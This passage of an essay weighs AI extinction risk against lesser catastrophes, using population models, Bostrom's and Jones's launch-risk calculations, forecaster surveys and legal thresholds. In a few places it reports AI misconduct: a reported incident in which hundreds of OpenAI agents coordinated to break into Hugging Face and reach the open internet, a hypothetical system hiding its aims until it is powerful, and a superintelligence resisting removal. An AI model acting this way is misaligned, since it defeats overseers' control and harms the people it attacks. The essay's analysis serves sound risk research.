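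Background risk can have a large effect on practical decisions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a background risk of 20% per century and gets $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. He puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life. But with a background risk of 1% and a permanent reduction in biological risk, the cost returns to $18 to $50. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, which saves less of the future if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards.

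### How many people there will be

Calculations like Bostrom's often assume that the population stays near the number that the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. Demographers don't expect this. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965, and many countries are well below the two or so needed to keep a population steady. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 and only another 20 to 30 billion people are ever born, even without a catastrophe.

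With 30 billion future lives, extinction would be about five times as bad as the deaths in the 99% disaster. But if the survivors had too few children to replace themselves, the population would never return to its earlier size, and the disaster would also prevent about 99% of future births. The total loss would then be nearly as great as in extinction, and the difference between peace and the 99% disaster would be greater than the difference between that disaster and extinction. Thorstad reports a related result from Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden that, in standard population models, a medium-sized shock such as a war or famine may reduce the number of future lives by between a tenth and a hundredth as much as extinction would.

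This projection is a serious problem for anyone who treats 10^14 lives as a safe minimum, but it is a weak basis for predicting the next thousand years. It assumes that current attitudes to having children will last for centuries. Birth rates could recover if groups with larger families came to make up more of the population, or if technology made raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling even in the groups with the most children, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not reverse the trend. Those are good reasons to doubt that birth rates will recover quickly, but they don't rule out a recovery over hundreds of years.

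Advanced AI makes the projection even less certain. If conscious digital minds are possible and their lives have value, the number of valuable future lives need not follow human birth rates. Thorstad notes that a digital population designed to value expansion could come much closer than humans to filling the available space. Whether the future is long and populous would then depend more on what kinds of minds people create than on how many children they have.

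### Whether the danger will pass

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk need not stay high. Humanity may be living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If people get through this period, the risk could fall to a very low level and stay there.

*High Risk, Low Reward* shows how much this would change. The table assumes a 20% risk of extinction per century during the dangerous period, and gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

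| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing extinction risk now has high value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of one weekend with a person who faces that chance every day for a year. If both could expect a long life afterwards, the first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

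Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser and that the danger will then pass. Ord writes of "civilisational virtues" such as patience and unity, which humanity could develop even if individuals did not change much. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk. Unity, for example, would lead governments to care about everyone and not only their own citizens. But this would give the governments of India and China less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction, because each country already contains more than 15% of the world's people.

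Another argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. If they divide their resources well, risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he points out that the model treats consumption as the source of danger. Risks from AI and engineered diseases, however, come mainly from new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Each government may also leave others to pay for safety.

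Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord thinks these make up very little of the total risk. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection against a hostile superintelligence. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but establishing them would take many thousands of years, which is too long if the risk is 20% per century.

These objections show that nobody should be confident that the danger will soon pass. But the case for Parfit's large margin doesn't require confidence. Return to the example of 100 million births a year, and suppose there is a 90% chance that the annual extinction risk stays at 0.1% forever. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that it drops to almost nothing after 200 years. Humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving those 200 years, so the expected number of future lives is at least:

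0.10 × 0.82 × 10^14 ≈ 8 × 10^12

That makes extinction about 1,000 times as bad as the deaths in the 99% disaster. A one-in-ten chance of lasting safety restores most of what was lost to background risk, and even a 1% chance would leave the ratio above 100. This reasoning is harder to accept at very small probabilities, because a remote chance of an enormous future can outweigh almost anything else. But showing that the chance of lasting safety is that remote would take a strong argument, and Thorstad claims only that the existing arguments for lasting safety are inconclusive.

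Superintelligence might provide the missing reason for risk to fall. Thorstad mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks, but he leaves it aside as too large a subject for one paper. For AI catastrophes, however, it may be the most important case. If an aligned superintelligence could keep humanity safe for a million years, extinction shortly before its arrival would be far worse than Thorstad's pessimistic figures imply. But an entity able to stop every war and every dangerous laboratory for that long could probably also stop every attempt to remove it, so if it were tyrannical, the tyranny could be permanent.

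## The view that harm to people now alive should set the ranking

Nearly all the value in Parfit's and Bostrom's calculations belongs to people who will be born only if humanity survives. Someone with a person-affecting view leaves those people out, since they lose nothing by never existing. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it kills people and cuts projects short.

The disagreement is clearest when nobody dies early. Suppose a superintelligence persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and the last human dies peacefully 120 years later. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, another utilitarian, argued in 1967 that we have a moral duty to make people happy but none to create more happy people. If everyone freely chose to be childless, he saw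 no duty to continue the species. If the superintelligence used an engineered virus instead, both philosophers could condemn it, but Narveson's reasons would all concern its victims.

### What extinction takes from the living

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why causing human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent a great many worthwhile lives, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain and early death, and distress people who saw it coming. She accepts only the last two. Her argument relies on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only someone who exists at some time can have grounds to reject a principle, so people who are never born have no complaint.

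Knowing that humanity will end could cause people severe distress. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many people would stop caring about much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer. If he is right, people now alive have a large stake in the existence of later generations, even if those generations have no claim to be born. If extinction came without warning, people would not feel this despair, but their work would still be left unfinished.

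In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick denies that we have reason to create people for the sake of the happiness they would enjoy, but he thinks humanity is valuable in itself and so worth preserving. His view makes extinction bad even if it harms nobody, so it isn't strictly person-affecting. But it gives no reason to multiply that badness by 10^14 future lives.

### Objections to leaving out the unborn

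Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but pain. But if nobody can gain by being born, it seems nobody can lose by it either. Defenders of the person-affecting view usually reply that the suffering child would exist and have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never created has none.

Parfit raised a harder problem. If a government lets people use up the world's resources, that policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and after a couple of centuries everyone alive might owe their existence to it. Their lives are poorer than the lives other people would have had, but the policy made none of them worse off, so on a strict person-affecting view there is nothing wrong with it.

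Frick answers that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on those people existing. He compares this to promising: we should keep the promises we make, but that is no reason to make more. Similarly, we should see to it that whoever is born has a good life, but we don't have to create anyone.

Under a permanent dictatorship, people would keep being born into oppression, and each of them would have a complaint against whoever set it up. Someone who accepts Frick's answer could therefore think permanent totalitarian control is worse than a quick extinction, while someone who counts only people now alive might think extinction is worse.

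John Broome objects that it is inconsistent to hold that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or the same child with a much better life. The third option is better than the second because it is better for the child. But if adding a person is neutral, both options with a child seem exactly as good as having no child, and therefore as good as each other. Defenders can avoid the contradiction by saying that the options with and without a child can't be compared precisely, but this makes it harder to say how a future with billions of extra people compares with one without them.

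These objections are strongest against the strictest form of the view. They don't show that possible people should count for as much as living ones, and many people who find the objections compelling still find it hard to believe that a child who is never conceived has lost anything.

### Why extinction can still rank first

Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, who have perhaps 40 years left on average, so they would lose about 328 billion years of life. In Parfit's 99% disaster, the loss would be about 325 billion years. Extinction is still the worst of the sudden disasters, but only by about 1%. If the 99% disaster were twice as likely as extinction, preventing it would deserve nearly twice the effort, other things equal.

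In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore the far future. They point out that arguments based on future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present one, and say that democratic governments can't base policy on such arguments. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem.

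US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This is a way of valuing small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a country of 330 million people, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of extinction is then worth:

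- 330 million × 0.001 = 330,000 expected deaths avoided.
- 330,000 × $10 million = $3.3 trillion.

That is about 12% of a year's US GDP, without counting foreigners or future people. But it is the most the country should pay for such a cut, and perhaps nobody knows how to achieve one.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) builds this uncertainty into a model. He assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in about ten years' time. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even with no weight on future generations, the optimal policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which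 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was usually zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These proportions depend on ranges he chose, since nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes. The simulations are better evidence that a small risk to everyone alive can justify a large budget than they are of how large that budget should be.

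### How the same view can favour speed

Jones assumes in the spending model that people will develop AI. But someone who cares only about people now alive also has to consider what those people would lose without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine improves dramatically.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that an aligned superintelligence would find ways to reverse ageing. If everyone's annual risk of death stayed as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

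Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once, and *L* the number of years people can expect to live if it doesn't. Launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × *L* > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/*L*

With *L* = 1,000, a person who counts only years of life should accept any risk up to 96%. The limit is 97% with Bostrom's 1,400 years, and it would be 33% if success added only 20 years, making *L* 60.

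The limits are so high because alignment would be worth so much to the people who survived. At *L* = 1,000, success gives each person 960 extra years, and extinction takes away 40. By this measure, the gain from success is 24 times the loss from extinction. Making a launch safer is also very valuable, since each percentage point removed from the risk is worth ten years of life per person, or about 82 billion years in total.

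Bostrom counted all future generations when he earlier argued for accepting very long delays. His new calculation leaves them out, and he says its results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

The surgery comparison also has a weakness, because a patient accepts the risk only for himself, while a launch would impose it on everyone, including people who would refuse. The sum treats a launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to one that would certainly kill 95% of people and give the rest a thousand years of life. Few people would accept the second, and many think a risk of losing everyone at once is worse still. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) notes that this intuition could justify a lower limit on risk than his own models give.

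### What lowers the acceptable risk

The 96% figure assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the next one. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He also considers people who value later years less. The table applies this risk aversion and discounting to *L* = 1,000, along with some doubt about whether superintelligence would lengthen life at all. The rows with a yearly discount use Bostrom's assumption that the annual risk of death stays constant.

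| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 96% |
| Value grows with the square root of the years left | 80% |
| 10% chance that success gives 1,000 years, otherwise 40 | 71% |
| Value falls by 3% for each year of waiting | 44% |
| 3% yearly discount and only a 10% chance of 1,000 years | 7% |

The last row combines two fairly ordinary doubts, which together remove most of the case for taking a large risk. Better health and greater wealth would raise the limits again. For example, if life after a successful launch were both longer and twice as good, the 44% limit would rise to 72%.

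Doubt about the benefits seems reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about experiments applies strongly to ageing, because it could take decades to confirm that a treatment adds decades of life. The owners of an aligned system might also keep its medicines for themselves.

Jones's models in *The A.I. Dilemma* give a similar result when the benefit is money. In the first, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it, a figure he says he made up to illustrate the trade-off. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If extra income loses its value faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, they shouldn't start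 under either assumption.

In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, at launch. If extra income loses value at the faster rate, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and even infinite income raises the limit only to 7.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, raising lifespans from 100 to 200 years, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Someone already rich gains little from more money but can still gain a lot from a longer life. Jones also counts people born later, so the model isn't strictly person-affecting, but it shows that the case for taking large risks depends far more on medicine than on wealth.

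### The option to wait

A risk below the limit is still a bad one to take if waiting would reduce it. Suppose that *L* is 1,000 and that launching now carries a 20% risk, which gives a life expectancy of 800 years. If five years of safety research would lower the risk to 5%, waiting gives about 843 years, after allowing for people who die in the meantime.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. The table gives some of his results for a person who values every year equally. Progress of 10% a year means that each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

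| Yearly safety progress | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching now can be better than waiting if safety improves very slowly, because people would die during the wait for little extra safety, while a short wait is enough if safety improves quickly. If the chance that a launch would kill everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, people would launch after 9.4 years, when that chance would still be about 19%.

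These delays are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people would die while waiting. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 years left to live. But the actual death rate, 170,000 people a day, is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive now will die old. If the model used the actual rate, rising as today's population ages, the same reasoning would favour waiting roughly 15 to 20 years in that case, until the risk is below 10%.

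The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Someone who expects to live for two more years may gain nothing from a safer launch in ten, while a healthy child can wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left. Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he has a personal reason to want a delay if he is right about the danger.

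Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living far beyond it adds little. On this view, a 1,000-year life would be worth much less, and a risky launch would mainly threaten people under about 70. Bostrom replies that we undervalue long lives because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it gives us little idea how much anyone would value their nine-hundredth year.

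Bostrom suggests moving quickly until a system is ready, then pausing before using it widely. Researchers could learn much more by testing the real system than by studying weaker ones, so the first months of a pause might bring the largest gains in safety. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He prefers that a leading developer use its own head start for the pause, because a government ban could push the work into military programmes or become permanent. But he admits that the leading companies are only months apart, which may leave little time to pause.

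Selfish decision-makers may not use that time well. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that people who care about their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Binder warns that sharing safety techniques with them might not reduce the danger, since they could respond by launching AGI sooner.

Progress against ageing could give people now alive a selfish reason to wait for a safer superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if they became confident that ordinary research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they would lose less from a 50-year delay than they would from a ten-year delay at present death rates.

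## The view that lesser catastrophes should come first

A person can agree with Parfit that extinction would be far worse than any smaller disaster and still want governments to work mainly on the smaller ones. People who hold this view expect AI to contribute to engineered epidemics or attacks on power grids well before it could threaten the whole species. They also think people understand these dangers better and have a clearer idea of how to prevent them.

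The chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity can't be lower than the chance of extinction, because any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth. It is probably much higher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI could devastate institutions worldwide without causing extinction, which would take some further mechanism to kill every survivor.

The claim that extinction is a distant worry has held up less well. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. But it argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms, because companies were not close to building such a system. It cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.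 It also claims there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research as well as an ordinary human technician.

That was in July 2025. Over the next two months, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the people at leading companies. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that by September 2026, AI systems were answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and a swarm of 700 agents inside OpenAI had hacked into another company. That month, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss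 of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

All this makes it hard to argue that the problem can safely wait, though it doesn't show that extinction is close. Brookings also argues, with less reliance on dates, that work on urgent harms could help with later dangers, because correcting the faults of present systems may give researchers clues about how to control more capable ones.

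### Risks that may turn out to be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a tool under human control, call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that we might find out through research. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The actual odds were always either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled which. More observation is much less likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade, because that depends on choices people haven't made yet.

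"AI as Normal Technology" argues that an AI is unlikely to turn the world into paperclips, because organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

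This is a good reason to expect that people will catch systems that take orders too literally, but a weaker reason to expect them to catch a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. They may be right, but nobody knows how well these methods would work on a system much more capable than its examiners.

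Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She thinks scientific claims must be possible to disprove, and that predictions of extinction aren't detailed enough to be. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is confident about extinction, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. When astronomers faced a speculative risk of their own, they measured it as fast as they could.

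### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want governments to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think it is a mistake to rely on AI models to refuse dangerous requests. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or from someone who wants to steal passwords. The harm comes from how an attacker combines many innocent steps, so defenders should focus on the places where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browsers and operating systems.

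The same reasoning applies to engineered diseases. An attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also protects against attackers who never use AI. Stronger defences for a power grid would protect it against criminals, foreign governments and misaligned AI systems. Someone can support all these measures without knowing which threat to fear most.

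Some measures do force a choice between reducing one risk and reducing another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing models openly, because wide access gives defenders good tools and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. They admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. The opposite policy, nonproliferation, limits who can have powerful AI. It might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, and one leaked model could defeat the policy.

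*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay published by the Knight Institute in 2026, argues that nonproliferation would also be far harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is difficult to get, whereas rivals can match the best AI systems within months. The essay offers software security as a precedent. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

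Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was rough, since for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and they complain that governments have invested little in protecting them. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. Lesser catastrophes are easier to prevent in the sense that people know what would help, but governments may not do it.

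### When there is no second attempt

Resilience depends on having survivors who can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how this worked with self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, had worse safety results than its rival Waymo and lost its licence. Regulators and customers could punish a bad company because nearly everyone survived its mistakes.

A society that does too little to prevent extinction can't correct the mistake, whereas one that does too little about AI-assisted epidemics can do more after the first one, at a terrible cost. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord, who calls an existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history" and "the point where we failed". All the useful work on preventing such a catastrophe has to be done beforehand, which counts in favour of starting early even if the danger is less likely.

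But it doesn't show which precautions would work, and smaller failures may be the best way to find out. OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, investigators then published details of gaps in OpenAI's testing and of how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Within weeks, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about slowing down.

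A warning like this helps only if dangerous systems fail visibly while they are still weak. Systems with ordinary faults are likely to do so, but a system that conceals its aims is much less likely to.

### What forecasters expect

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and 80 experts on various dangers. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and then revised their numbers. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

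In 2023, AI Impacts asked a much larger number of AI researchers how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and its analysis included 1,580 of those who replied. The median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

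| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 12% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
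| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject in late spring 2026, asking about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg considers the institute's polls the best available attempt to predict such events. Insider.gr reports that Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill us all was "probably not", but with odds that remain worryingly high.

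These numbers are not directly comparable, because AI Impacts includes disempowerment that leaves everyone alive and the tournament does not. The AI researchers' median could rise because more of them fear losing control, even if no more of them fear dying.

Answers also depend on how researchers choose participants and word questions. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of 40–60% before the event began, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two ways of asking when machines will be able to do all human work produced medians more than 69 years apart. The extinction question seems less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of it in 2023 all gave a median of 5% or 10%.

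Stable answers can still be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. But he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, rejecting such estimates as a basis for policy because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This objection also applies to their side's case for putting lesser catastrophes first, since no AI-assisted epidemic has killed a tenth of humanity either. If such estimates are worthless, nobody can say how much likelier the lesser catastrophe is than extinction.

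When asked about the next thirty years, more AI researchers worry about lesser harms than about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that 83% thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Authoritarian control, growing inequality, and dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses each worried roughly 70%, while powerful AI with badly set goals worried 46%. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

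These answers are consistent with a 10% median for extinction or disempowerment. Someone can think that deepfakes are almost certain to cause trouble and that a takeover has a one-in-ten chance, and worry about both. We can learn from the answers which dangers many researchers take seriously, but little about which would do the most harm.

### A tenth of humanity or all of it

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 1% chance of extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected deaths are:

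- Lesser disaster: 0.10 × 820 million = 82 million.
- Extinction: 0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million.

The two are equal in expected deaths. Giving any weight to future lives makes the chance of extinction worse, as long as the world recovers from the lesser disaster. For example, if we use the low figure of 10^11 future lives and count each as a thousandth of a life today, extinction adds the equivalent of 100 million deaths, and a 1% chance of it adds one million to the expected loss. If future lives count fully, that 1% chance adds a billion.

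In the tournament's median forecasts, a catastrophe that stops short of extinction is more likely than extinction, but it causes fewer expected deaths unless it kills much more than a tenth of humanity. For the AI experts, the chance of such a catastrophe is roughly 12% − 3% = 9%, though subtracting medians is only approximate. If each one killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the expected deaths would be about 74 million, compared with 246 million from extinction. For the superforecasters, the figures would be about 14 million and 31 million.

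These figures leave out disasters that kill fewer than a tenth of humanity, which are most of what people who hold this view want to prevent. An attack that killed 20 million people would have to happen about 12 times this century to match the experts' expected deaths from extinction, but only once or twice to match the superforecasters'. People who share the superforecasters' doubts could therefore put lesser catastrophes first based on deaths alone, but people who share the experts' fears probably couldn't.

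Priority also depends on how much the work reduces each risk. If all 10^11 future lives count fully in the earlier tie, the expected loss from extinction is about 1.08 billion lives. A year's work that cut the chance of the lesser disaster by a fifth would save about 16 million expected lives. If the same work on extinction cut its chance by only a hundredth, it would save about 11 million. The lesser disaster would then come first, even for someone who cares about future people. With 10^14 future lives, extinction would come first, because cutting its chance by a hundredth would save ten billion expected lives.

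Humanity might also never recover from the lesser disaster. If the chance of that were *q*, the chance of losing the future in this way would be 10% × *q*, which exceeds the 1% chance of extinction if *q* is greater than 10%. A value that high seems unlikely for one sudden loss of a tenth of humanity, since earlier populations have recovered from worse. It is less clear how high *q* would be for a society already weakened by years of smaller harms.

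### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through many smaller disruptions. These would gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until an event that a healthy society could have survived caused a permanent collapse. She calls this "accumulative" risk and contrasts it with the "decisive" risk most writers describe, in which a superintelligence causes the catastrophe abruptly.

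Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals can get into important networks through household devices. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and no country can organise help.

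No single harm in the story is existential, and several resemble things that already happen. If Kasirzadeh is right, protecting elections and hospitals also helps prevent existential catastrophe, so there is less need to choose between addressing present dangers and future ones. She wants regulators in each sector to share data on how harms combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI.

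One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Connectedness explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why it would last. Supply chains and economies largely recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The 2040 story shows why recovery would be slow and difficult, but the loss would be permanent only with a further step, such as a ruined environment or a regime nobody can remove.

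Even without that step, the harms could be enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, systemic problems such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. Kasirzadeh relies largely on attackers, while they worry about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. Unlike her, they also consider the result unlikely to be existential. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they should have said more clearly that resilience is meant for these diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes.

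### Where laws and companies draw the line

Lawmakers and AI companies use "catastrophic" for events far smaller than most in this debate. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The table compares its threshold with three others.

| Rule | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
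| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

In each case, reaching either the human or the financial threshold is enough. OpenAI calls this level of damage "severe harm", and Anthropic gave its figures as examples of large-scale devastation. New York later amended its act to bring it closer to California's, and Anthropic has revised its policy several times.

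Every threshold in the table is low enough to cover a lesser catastrophe, since fifty people are about one in every 164 million people alive. A low threshold also covers extinction, because an event that kills everyone passes it, and it gives regulators something they might observe and investigate. SB 53 includes a model escaping its developer's control among the possible causes of a catastrophe.

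The thresholds are less suited to harms that don't cause many deaths or costly damage at once. Under SB 53, the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so a long series of smaller harms like those in Kasirzadeh's story might never qualify. A seizure of power that killed nobody and destroyed nothing could also fall below the thresholds, even if it was permanent.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts

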